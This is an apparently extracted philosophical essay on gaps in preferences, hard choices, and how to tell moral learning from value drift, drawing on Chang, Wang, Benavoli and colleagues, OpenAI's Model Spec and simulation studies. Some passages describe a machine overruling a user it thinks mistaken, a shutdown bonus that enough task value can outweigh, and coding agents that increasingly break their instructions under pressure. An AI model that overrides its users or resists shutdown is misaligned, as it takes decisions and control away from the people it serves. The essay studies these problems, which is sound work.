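An agent that detects a gap in its preferences still has no preference between the options. Wang says that to resolve the choice, it must come to prefer one option by deliberating, without learning any new facts about the options. People do this by reconsidering what they want and which of their aims come first. The Resolution Problem is that an AI agent would have to revise its objectives in a similar way, and Wang thinks none can.

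Until an agent can do this, it can defer to a person or pick at random. Deferring suits decisions like the liver policy, where people have time to deliberate and may think a machine should not make the decision. It does not suit a self-driving car, since a driver who had to take the wheel at every hard choice would be in danger. Random choice is quick and takes little effort, and Wang thinks it is fine for choosing a holiday but not for the student torn between his mother and the war. Even for the holiday, Chang would deny that the comparison between the cities justifies tossing a coin, though a traveller may still toss one to save time.

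Some decisions are too urgent to hand back to people and too serious to leave to chance. Wang thinks such decisions would give us some reason to build agents that can resolve hard choices. People could also choose a rule for these cases in advance. Laitinen and Sahlgren doubt that a robot's designers have the authority to choose one for its users, but the users could choose the rule themselves or have a say in it.

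An agent that can revise its objectives might adopt ones that people don't share. Wang says it should adjust them only within limits, but those limits may be hard to set. Its decisions would also become harder to explain, because the objectives behind them could change. But picking at random breaks the link between an agent's internal state and what it does. Wang argues that if we ever hold AI agents accountable for hard choices, we can do so only for the ones they resolved. Wang leaves open whether the benefits would outweigh the risks.

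Even an agent that resolves a hard choice might not learn anything moral by doing so. Wang says that a student who resolves his hard choice has remade himself, which is closer to making a commitment than to finding out that one option was better. Wang also holds that no known AI responds to reasons, because responding to a reason requires having thoughts that are about something. If that is right, an AI agent could acquire a new moral ranking by deliberating but could not learn it in the relevant sense.

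In *Hard Choices and Hard Limits for Artificial Intelligence*, Goodman (2021) argues that AI should never resolve hard choices. Machine-learning systems optimise a single number, and Goodman thinks no such number can represent options that are on a par. He adds that people's preferences may be undetermined until they choose, so a system can't simply infer them from earlier behaviour.

Goodman's main example is the definition of fairness in a hiring algorithm. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and 50 of the men and 30 of the women are qualified. An algorithm that selects exactly the qualified applicants treats qualified men and women alike, which satisfies one common definition. But it selects 50% of the men and 30% of the women, which violates another. Goodman concludes that such definitions are on a par and that only people can commit themselves to one of them.

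The conflict between the definitions doesn't establish this. One definition can be better than another even if each captures something the other misses, as two options on a Pareto front do. If the women have fewer qualifications because the local college excluded them, that may be a good reason to prefer one definition for this job. Goodman could reply that people who knew all of this would still disagree, but they might disagree because some of them were wrong.

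### Whether 2026 systems can revise their objectives

Wang states as fact that "no known technology" lets AI agents change their objectives the way people change their desires. Some algorithms can modify their own reward models to a limited extent, but Wang discounts these because people design the process and its purposes.

This now seems too strong as a claim about what machines can do. An agent built on a current language model can compare two job offers at length, conclude that predictable hours should count for more than pay, save this conclusion to its memory and apply it to later offers. If an objective is whatever reliably guides an agent's choices, the agent has revised one. People designed the agent's memory and training, but Wang counts humans as able to revise their ends even though they didn't design their own brains or upbringing. The remaining difference is that developers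 keep authority over what the agent ends up valuing, which is a decision about control rather than a technical limit.

It is much less clear that such agents revise their priorities for good reasons. An agent could save an unsupported rule to its memory, such as the one Hosseini and colleagues' models used to compare bundles, and follow it for months. The rule would fill a gap in its preferences and make its later choices consistent, but nothing about the bundles would have shown that the rule was right.

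### What a forced choice teaches a machine

Wang also thinks people's choices are poor evidence of what they value when options are hard to rank. Someone who books a trip to Lisbon may have preferred it all along, picked it arbitrarily or come to prefer it by deliberating. Alessio Benavoli, Alessandro Facchini and Marco Zaffalon study a related problem mathematically in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*.

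In their model, a machine learns a person's preferences from her choices and then recommends something new. It can carry out the recommendation, do nothing or ask her. If she never makes mistakes, asking is never worse than the alternatives. But if she sometimes chooses the option that is worse for her and the machine is certain what she wants, it does better to decide for her.

Now suppose she can't rank Lisbon and Barcelona, but the machine's designers require her to choose. Benavoli and colleagues assume that she settles on a weight each time and that it varies somewhat from one occasion to the next. If option x is ahead of y by *a* on the first goal and by *b* on the second, she chooses x with a probability of about

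Φ((*ta* + (1 − *t*)*b*) / (τ|*a* − *b*|)),

where *t* is her average weight on the first goal, τ is how much the weight typically varies, and Φ again converts a number into a probability. Lisbon is 4 ahead on affordability and 4 behind on architecture. If her weight averages 0.55 and typically varies by 0.1, she chooses Lisbon about 69% of the time and Barcelona about 31%. She would never choose a hotel that was worse on both counts, so there is nothing wrong with her judgment. But a machine that assumes she has one complete ranking will interpret her changes of mind as mistakes.

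Using the average weight, Lisbon is worth 6.65 and Barcelona 6.25. If the machine is certain of these figures, it expects 0.69 × 6.65 + 0.31 × 6.25, or about 6.53, from asking her. It expects 6.65 from booking Lisbon without asking, so it won't ask. Because the designers didn't let her say that she couldn't rank the cities, they made a reasonable person look unreliable and gave the machine a reason to overrule her.

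One remedy is for the machine to remain uncertain about what a person wants, since asking her may then be worth the risk of a mistake. Benavoli and colleagues ran 1,000 simulations in which machines learned from 30 noisy choices. A machine that used only its best estimate of the person's preferences never deferred to her, while machines that tracked their uncertainty sometimes did.

The other remedy is to drop completeness and let her decline to rank the options. The machine then learns a separate utility for each of her conflicting goals. In one simulation, it recovered two hidden utilities from 100 choices in which the simulated person could keep more than one option. Booking Lisbon without asking no longer ranks above asking, because Lisbon isn't better on both utilities. Benavoli and colleagues prove that if the person is otherwise rational, asking is never worse than the alternatives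 by this standard.

This allows the machine to ask but doesn't require it to. Their model also assumes that she keeps her existing plan unless the new one is better, so being asked doesn't help her fill the gap. Chang's design, by contrast, is meant to help the person decide. Wang also doubts that designers could collect the right data from ordinary people, who may not know whether they are indifferent between two things or unable to rank them. The simulation doesn't test this, because it assumes that no two options are exactly equal.

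Benavoli and colleagues instead propose a lexical ranking for shutdown, which works like alphabetical order. The agent first compares options by whether they comply with the current command about shutdown, and considers its tasks only when options tie on this. A numerical bonus for obeying is less reliable. If the bonus is 100 and each completed task is worth 30, four tasks outweigh it. If the bonus were infinite, every way of obeying would be worth the same infinite amount, and the agent couldn't tell good work from bad.

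POST makes an agent safe by keeping a gap in its preferences, while the lexical ranking leaves no gap. The designers have to build the ranking in, because an agent might not learn it from examples of people's choices. Benavoli and colleagues acknowledge that few rules are clear enough to come first in this way. A robot that put "do not kill" above everything else might refuse to drive to get coffee, since any drive has some chance of killing someone.

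### Rules that leave trade-offs to the model

AI companies also publish rules that leave many rankings open. OpenAI's Model Spec describes how the company wants its models to behave. In October 2026, OpenAI reorganised it around five values: faithfulness to human intent, minimising harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need good judgment for situations their instructions don't address.

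In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Zvi Mowshowitz points out that these values often conflict, and complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so give little guidance for difficult cases. If several ways of weighing honesty against care fit everything OpenAI has written, a model still has to answer the user. OpenAI's training may lead it to weigh them the same way every time, without anyone having decided that this way was right.

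For some choices, OpenAI does want the model to hand the question back. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) gives the example of a user comparing job offers. The model may assume that predictable hours matter to her because she said so before, but it should tell her it is assuming this and let her correct it. This resembles Chang's hiring system and has the same problem with drift. The user may have made the remark after one exhausting week, and she may not think to correct the assumption.

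Mowshowitz also quotes a passage on predicting what users want. Under it, a model may point out that someone could regret sending an angry email, but it should not treat its prediction "as a decision the user has already made". Chang makes the same distinction between predicting a commitment and making one.

In another case, a user tells the model not to let her order sweets on impulse. If she later asks for a lava cake, the model checks with her first, and orders it if she says she wants it despite her earlier instruction. Mowshowitz thinks people should be able to bind themselves more firmly. OpenAI's rule fits Chang's view that people can withdraw a commitment whenever they like, but it treats a user who has reconsidered her diet the same as one who has given in to impulse.

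People can also settle some of the open questions for the model. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a survey of more than 1,000 people about how the company's models should behave. OpenAI changed the Model Spec in some places where respondents disagreed with it, and may have learned something from them if they noticed considerations it had missed. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* (2026) reports that current models don't yet fully follow the new version, and that OpenAI is exploring training methods to help them internalise its principles. A model that merely learned to match the revised rules would adopt the new rankings whether OpenAI had changed them because of a good argument or only because a majority wanted the change.

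## What separates moral learning from value drift when a gap is filled

When someone fills a preferential gap, her new ranking doesn't show whether she learned anything. *The Specification Trap* (2025), which argues against relying on values fixed in advance to keep AI systems safe, lists it as an open question how to distinguish healthy value development from drift or manipulation. The eight cases suggest seven tests. A change might count as moral learning only if:

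- it reverses nothing the person already preferred
- reasons for the new ranking produced it
- the order in which she met the options did not decide it
- she could have corrected course along the way
- she endorses it both before and afterwards
- it fits her other moral verdicts and helps explain them
- she could have got it wrong

None of these is enough by itself, and some would exclude changes that are plainly moral learning.

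### Keeping every earlier preference

An agent that prefers A+ to A and ranks neither against B can put B above both, between them or below both and still prefer A+ to A. This would also be true if it chose B's place by tossing a coin.

The test gets easier to pass as the number of options grows. Suppose the career-chooser has ranked ten law jobs by pay and ten orchestra jobs by pay, but hasn't ranked any law job against any orchestra job. She can merge the two lists without ties in 184,756 ways, all of which keep her old preferences. Elsa, whose cult made her love jazz, also passes the test.

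The same test excludes some of the clearest examples of moral learning. People who had defended slavery and came to oppose it reversed a firm preference. In Mark Twain's *Adventures of Huckleberry Finn*, Huck helps Jim escape from slavery on a raft down the Mississippi. Bennett (1974), in *The Conscience of Huckleberry Finn*, points out that all of Huck's principles favour turning Jim in. Huck believes Jim belongs to Miss Watson, who has never done Huck any harm. He sets out to report Jim, but Jim calls him his only friend. When two men hunting for runaways ask whether the man on his raft is black or white, Huck lies and says the man is white.

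On Bennett's reading, Huck hasn't learned that slavery is wrong. He acts out of sympathy, thinks he has been weak and wicked, and decides to stop bothering about right and wrong. Nomy Arpaly and Timothy Schroeder read him more generously, as acting for a moral reason without knowing it. On either reading, Huck still believes he ought to have turned Jim in. To learn what he got right, he would have to reverse that judgement, which an agent that could only fill gaps could never do.

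A firm preference may also change when someone discovers a new option. In *Preference Change*, Cadilhac, Asher and colleagues (2015) describe a woman who would rather eat fish than soup and has never heard of turmeric. She tastes a turmeric soup and now prefers it to any fish. Cadilhac and colleagues conclude that she has revised her old preference and not merely extended it. One could reply that she had never ranked turmeric soup, so she has only filled a gap. Both descriptions seem reasonable, so whether a change passes the test can depend on how finely one describes the options.

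Keeping old preferences still matters, because it means the agent has no objection to the change beforehand. But that doesn't mean the change will make the agent wiser.

### An agent that favours whatever it met first

An agent might fill each gap by preferring the option it met first, while keeping its preference for A+ over A and accepting whatever follows from its rankings so far. If it meets A, then B, then A+, it ranks A above B because A came first. It must then rank A+ above B, because it prefers A+ to A and A to B.

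| Order in which the agent meets the options | Its final ranking, best first |
|---|---|
| A+, A, B | A+, A, B |
| A, A+, B | A+, A, B |
| A, B, A+ | A+, A, B |
| A+, B, A | A+, B, A |
| B, A+, A | B, A+, A |
| B, A, A+ | B, A+, A |

Each of these rankings is complete and transitive and keeps the old preference, so someone who saw only one of them would find nothing wrong with it. But suppose A and A+ are patients who look after elderly relatives, A+ would gain a few more years from a kidney than A would, and B has waited longer than either. The agent's view of who should get the kidney then depends on whose file it opened first. An observer could discover this by giving the agent the files in a different order.

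The order test also flags the two friends who refused an anchovy pizza because they had turned down a better one earlier in the evening. It misses an agent that always prefers the patient whose name comes first in the alphabet, since that agent reaches the same ranking whatever order its choices come in. It also misses Elsa's cult, which could have made her love jazz whichever record it played first.

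The test excludes too much if we apply it strictly. Clara decided that misleading people was dishonest after she saw what it did to a colleague. If she had first met a dying relative whom the truth would only have hurt, she might have accepted white lies instead. People often need to see one thing before they can understand another, so we shouldn't dismiss Clara's view just because her experiences came in a helpful order. A fairer test is whether she would keep her view after meeting both the colleague and the relative.

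### Whether reasons did the work

The order of the files is not a reason to give one patient a kidney over another. Moral learning means something close to having reasons produce the ranking, but it is hard to check whether they did.

In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) ran a larger version of the earlier kidney experiment. They analysed the answers of 404 people who had each completed at least three sessions of 60 patient pairs. Six of the pairs came up twice in every session. On average, people changed their answers to these pairs between 6% and 20% of the time, and more often when the pairs involved more trade-offs.

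Keswani and colleagues also fitted a model to each person's answers in each session. In two groups, which together made up nearly half the participants, the models tended to become simpler over time. These people may have been getting tired and relying on whatever mattered most to them, or they may have been working out what mattered. Their choices fit both explanations, and Keswani and colleagues conclude that researchers need to learn people's reasons too.

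Asking for reasons isn't enough, since people in the trick-clipboard experiment argued fluently for views they had never held. Huck has the opposite problem, because every consideration he can put into words favours turning Jim in. A better method is to change the supposed reason and see whether the ranking changes. Suppose a woman says she put a patient first because his three relatives have nobody else to care for them. She then hears that his sister has moved in to look after them. If she still puts him first just as firmly, the relatives' need for him probably wasn't the reason.

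Filling a gap in someone's preferences calls for extra caution. In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) review research on how choosing something changes what people like, and report that it does so most often when their preferences were weak or uncertain to begin with. So the situations that leave most room for moral learning may also leave most room for influences that have nothing to do with reasons.

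A person may also sincerely respond to terrible reasons. Bennett contrasts Huck with Heinrich Himmler, who commanded the Nazi concentration camps. On Bennett's account, Himmler kept some human sympathy but believed that his principles required him to act against it. If he had started with no ranking between sparing people and killing them, and had filled the gap by applying those principles, he would have reasoned his way to mass murder. The test therefore has to require good reasons. Bennett admits that he can't prove his own morality is better than those he calls bad.

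### Being able to stop, and approving afterwards

One can try to judge a change only by how it came about, not by the reasons for it. A change passes Ammann's test if the person chose it and could have stopped it. What the cult did to Elsa fails this test, but the first of the million-dollar pills passes.

Two examples from the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn, which Cadilhac and colleagues discuss, show another limit. A man who is excited about a holiday can book it now or sleep on it. If he sleeps on it, there is a 50% chance that he will no longer think it worth the price. The same man, at a market where he thinks everything is overpriced, can ignore the sellers or listen to them. If he listens, there is a 50% chance that they will talk him into buying. In both cases he can act on his present preference or wait and perhaps change his mind, but it seems sensible to sleep on the holiday and foolish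 to listen to the sellers.

Both decisions have the same structure, so the difference must lie in what would change his mind. Cadilhac and colleagues explain the difference by supposing that he also prefers not to act on impulse. This accounts for both verdicts, but he could have acquired that preference well or badly too.

Asking whether the person endorses the change has a similar weakness. If she began with a gap, her earlier preferences don't conflict with either preference that might fill it. They may conflict with the method, since Elsa would probably have refused beforehand to let anyone drug her into loving jazz. So an earlier self can often judge the method better than the result.

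*Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how using AI can leave people less in control of their own lives, relies partly on whether users endorse their new views. Under its guidelines, a user has undergone "genuine moral learning" if she reflects on the AI's perspective, integrates it thoughtfully and feels that her new view authentically represents her values. These criteria are sensible for assessing a conversation, but a skilled manipulator would try to produce the same feeling. In *On the limits of idealized values*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2021) points out that someone who could brainwash a person into caring only about paperclips could probably also make her believe that the brainwashing had shown her the truth.

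Sometimes the earlier self is wrong. A defender of slavery might have refused to listen to a speech because he knew it would change his mind, and his refusal would not show that the speech was manipulative.

Kanwal and Tran want people's values to develop in ways that are coherent, endorsed on reflection, grounded in evidence and protected from manipulation. Together, these four tests rule out more than any one of them does alone, but whoever applies them must already know which influences are manipulative.

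### Fitting a ranking to other verdicts

Philosophers often test a moral judgement by asking how well it fits with other moral judgements. In the method called reflective equilibrium, a person adjusts her judgements about cases and her general principles until they support each other.

In *Does reflective equilibrium help us converge?* (2023), Freivogel gives the example of someone who believes that a judge must not frame an innocent person to save five hostages, and that a bystander must not push a man off a bridge to stop a trolley that will kill five. She also believes that a bystander may divert a trolley so that it kills one person instead of five. A simple principle, that one must let five die if saving them requires killing one, explains her views about the judge and the bridge but contradicts her view about diverting the trolley.

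Freivogel uses a computer model that scores each combination of judgements and principles by

Z = 0.55*A* + 0.35*S* + 0.10*F*.

Here *A* measures how well the principles account for the judgements, *S* how systematic the principles are, and *F* how close the judgements are to the person's initial ones. With these weights, the model selects the simple principle and drops the judgement that the bystander may divert the trolley. So fitting one's views together can require reversing a firm judgement, which fails the test of keeping old preferences. The person could instead look for another principle and keep all three judgements.

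Requiring views to fit together counts against the agent that favours whatever it met first. No principle about patients explains why a carer should on Monday come before someone who has waited longer, but on Thursday come after him. But several sets of views may each fit together well. Freivogel ran tens of thousands of simulations with randomly generated arguments and found that the method brought different views closer together and ruled out some views, but did not lead to a unique result.

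The results in *Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium* (2023), by Baumgaertner and Lassiter, are less encouraging. Their simulated agents consider one case at a time, as people usually do. When a principle conflicts with an intuition, an agent can ignore the intuition, put the case off, change the principle or tolerate a looser fit. Agents tended to diverge, and could do so even when they shared intuitions, starting principles and ways of updating. For example, two agents could start with the same views and meet the same cases, but reach different views because one ignores an intuition and the other changes a principle. Baumgaertner and Lassiter suspect that real communities reach agreement partly because people influence one another. If so, agreement is weak evidence that a community has learned something.

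*Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) argues that nobody can guard against harmful drift without some view about which values are better. It suggests that a new value may improve on an old one if the person who holds it, or her moral community, judges that it addresses an error or omission. Clara's new idea of honesty meets this test because her old one overlooked misleading truths. But accepting white lies would meet it too, because her old idea also overlooked the harm that honesty can do.

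### Whether there was anything to get wrong

A change can do well on most of these tests and still be a free choice, as the student's commitment to his mother is on Chang's account. Requiring that he could have got it wrong rules out the commitment, but not lucky guesses. Someone who tosses a coin to decide which patient has the stronger claim could get it wrong, but she learns nothing if she gets it right.

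The table applies the seven tests to a change from each case, with both Daniel and Elsa for jazz.

| Change | Keeps old preferences | Reasons produced it | Order did not decide it | Could correct course | Endorsed before and after | Fits other verdicts | Could have been wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student commits himself to his mother (Chang's view) | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
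| Office manager rules out some weights after thinking about a surgeon | Yes | Yes | Perhaps | Yes | Yes | Yes | Disputed |
| Daniel learns to love jazz by listening | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Perhaps | Yes |
| Elsa learns to love jazz in a cult | Yes | No | Yes | No | Only after | Perhaps | Yes |
| People come to like a holiday they only thought they had chosen | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Not if they knew of the trick | No | Yes |
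| Trader ranks the egg first to avoid exploitation | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Perhaps | No |
| John and David rank pizzas by contract | Yes | No | Yes | Only together | Yes | No | No |
| Care agent comes to prefer telling a man his bad news | Yes | Disputed | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Hiring committee realises that frightened patients hid their pain | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

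Two entries are disputed because Levi denied that a weighting can be true and Wang denies that any known AI responds to reasons. Daniel does well, but his change concerns music, not morality.

The hiring committee passes every test. Its members discovered a fact about patients, but they also learned something about morality, because the fact alone didn't fill the gap. They had to see the hidden pain as a reason to prefer the nurse who was better with frightened patients. A committee that cared nothing for patients' pain could have read the same complaints and still had no ranking.

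### Where a standard could come from

It is harder to say what could make a ranking wrong when everyone knows the facts. A person's old preferences either already imply the new ranking or give her no standard by which it could be a mistake. Moral realists, constructivists and expressivists answer this dilemma differently.

Moral realists hold that some things are right or wrong whatever anyone thinks about them. On their view, the standard for moral learning lies outside a person's preferences, so gaps in her preferences don't remove it. A patient who cares for three relatives may have the stronger claim to a kidney even if nobody at the hospital has ranked him, and the staff can be wrong about this just as they can be wrong about his blood type. This makes moral learning possible but gives little help in recognising it, because realists still have to explain how people find out such facts.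 Realists may also think that in some cases neither option is better, so that someone who came to believe one of them was better would be mistaken.

Constructivists hold that moral truths depend on what people would accept if they reasoned in the right way. A person's present preferences may not settle how two options rank, even though good reasoning from those preferences would, and she can get the ranking wrong by reasoning badly. Carlsmith discusses a related view, which he calls idealizing subjectivism. On this view, something is valuable for a person if, and because, she would value it after some ideal process, such as gaining full information. For example, a man might want to spend $10,000 on a grand piano, but would give the money to a malaria charity if he vividly imagined the lives it could save.

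Expressivists hold that moral judgements express attitudes, such as approval, instead of describing facts. The expressivist Simon Blackburn has tried to explain how people can still think their own moral judgements might be wrong. On his account, a doctor who says she may have been wrong to put the carer first is worrying that she would change her mind if she knew more or thought more clearly. This gives her a usable standard for most gaps, since she might revise a hurried ranking after thinking it over.

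Egan argues in *Quasi-realism and fundamental moral error* that this account fails for fundamental errors. Suppose the doctor's ranking would survive every change she would count as an improvement. Egan argues that, on Blackburn's account, she then can't be wrong by her own standards, though she can think other people are fundamentally wrong. Blackburn replied in *Truth and a Priori Possibility* (2009) that his view does not commit him to treating himself and others so differently. *Gibbardian Humility* (2014) reads Egan's objection as a charge of smugness and argues that expressivists can weaken it by considering what kind of vice smugness is. Egan's objection has less force against someone who has just filled a gap, because she has barely begun to test her new ranking.

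A realist, a constructivist and an expressivist would give the doctor much the same advice: find out more, think again and see whether the ranking lasts. They would differ if two careful hospitals reached opposite rankings and neither would ever revise its own. The realist would conclude that at least one ranking is wrong. The constructivist might accept both, if good reasoning can lead to different conclusions from different starting points. An expressivist at one hospital can call the other's ranking wrong, and in doing so she expresses her own attitude to the patients.

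### Reflection with several end points

Carlsmith worries that ideal reflection may not have a single result even for one person. Full information wouldn't settle how to resolve a conflict between two values, and the values a person ends up with could depend on what she learned first. He imagines a novel that contains no falsehoods and regularly turns its readers into egoists. An altruist might consider it brainwashing before reading it, but afterward she would think it had shown her something important. It is unclear whether her ideal self should be someone who has read it.

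Carlsmith suspects that if we choose an ideal process without considering the person's own attitudes, any process more detailed than "learn everything" will build in values that need a defence. We could let her choose the process, but she may be undecided about that too, or choose badly. Letting her ideal self choose is circular, because we need the process to find out who her ideal self is.

Reflection might still rule out a lot. Carlsmith says that none of his remotely plausible ideal selves wants to torture cats, so devoting himself to it would be a mistake. We can treat the possible end points of reflection like the set of utility functions that represents an agent with gaps in its preferences, and look for the preferences they all share.

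Suppose the career-chooser accepts any weight on income from 0.4 to 0.6. If she reflected ideally, she would settle on a weight between 0.45 and 0.55, depending on which books she read first. She is comparing the clarinet, which scores (2, 8) for income and artistic satisfaction, with an ordinary law career at (8, 2) and a better-paid one at (10, 2).

| Weight on income | Clarinet | Ordinary law career | Better-paid law career |
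|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 5.6 | 4.4 | 5.2 |
| 0.45 | 5.3 | 4.7 | 5.6 |
| 0.55 | 4.7 | 5.3 | 6.4 |
| 0.60 | 4.4 | 5.6 | 6.8 |

At first she can't rank the clarinet against either law career, since it beats both at 0.4 and loses to both at 0.6. But she would prefer the better-paid law career to the clarinet wherever her reflection ended, so she can learn that preference. Whether she would prefer the ordinary law career depends on where her reflection ended, so if she ranks it above the clarinet, she goes further than her reflection supports.

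Carlsmith thinks people at this stage have to create their values, and that no ideal self can do it for them. His view resembles Chang's, and he borrows some of her terms. He expects such a choice to differ from an arbitrary pick, but says he hasn't worked out how. A realist could reply that reflection that can end in several places is an unreliable way to find the truth.

### Many small steps

A person's values may also move a long way through small changes that each seem harmless. If she only fills gaps, she keeps every preference she started with, which limits how far her values can move. But they can still move far if a gap is wide. The office manager who permits every weight on typing from 0 to 1 could rule out a few low weights each year and end up caring only about typing.

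The limit disappears if gaps can reopen, as they do when someone follows Levi's advice to suspend judgement. Suppose the person choosing a career compares the clarinet with a badly paid law job that scores (5, 2). The clarinet ranks higher whenever the weight on income is below two-thirds.

| What she does | Weights on income she accepts | Clarinet or badly paid law job? |
|---|---|---|
| Starts out | 0.4 to 0.6 | Prefers the clarinet |
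| Rules out some low weights | 0.5 to 0.6 | Prefers the clarinet |
| Takes some higher weights seriously | 0.5 to 0.7 | No ranking |
| Rules out some low weights | 0.6 to 0.7 | No ranking |
| Takes some higher weights seriously | 0.6 to 0.8 | No ranking |
| Rules out some low weights | 0.7 to 0.8 | Prefers the law job |

She drops some preferences when she widens the range and gains others when she narrows it, but no single step reverses a preference. Yet she ends up preferring a job she once firmly ranked below the clarinet.

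Comparing her final ranking with her first would reveal the reversal, but the same test would also count a former defender of slavery's change of mind as drift. It is more useful to collect the reasons for all the steps and ask whether together they support the whole change. They may well support it if she took higher weights seriously because she had a child to support, but not if she was copying slightly richer colleagues each time.

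*Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (2026) tested AI coding agents whose instructions conflicted with values such as security and privacy. Under pressure from comments in the code to follow those values instead, the agents tended to break their instructions more often as the work went on, so a check at the start would not have been enough. They resisted pressure to give up security or privacy. This suggests that the agents were increasingly acting on values they already had, not acquiring new ones.

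Small changes can also matter across a population. In *The Failure Happens Before the Drift* (2026), language models played people with assigned values who held repeated conversations. By the stricter of two measures, values drifted in only 1.9% of these simulated people when GPT-4o played them, and in 6.4% with the model that drifted most. Even so, the conversations could systematically distort the spread of values in the population.

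Suppose 1,000 people have no ranking between privacy and convenience, and 60 of them come to have one. If 30 go each way, the balance of opinion stays the same. If all 60 come to favour convenience, they have probably responded to something they share, such as a good argument they all heard or a recommender system they all use.
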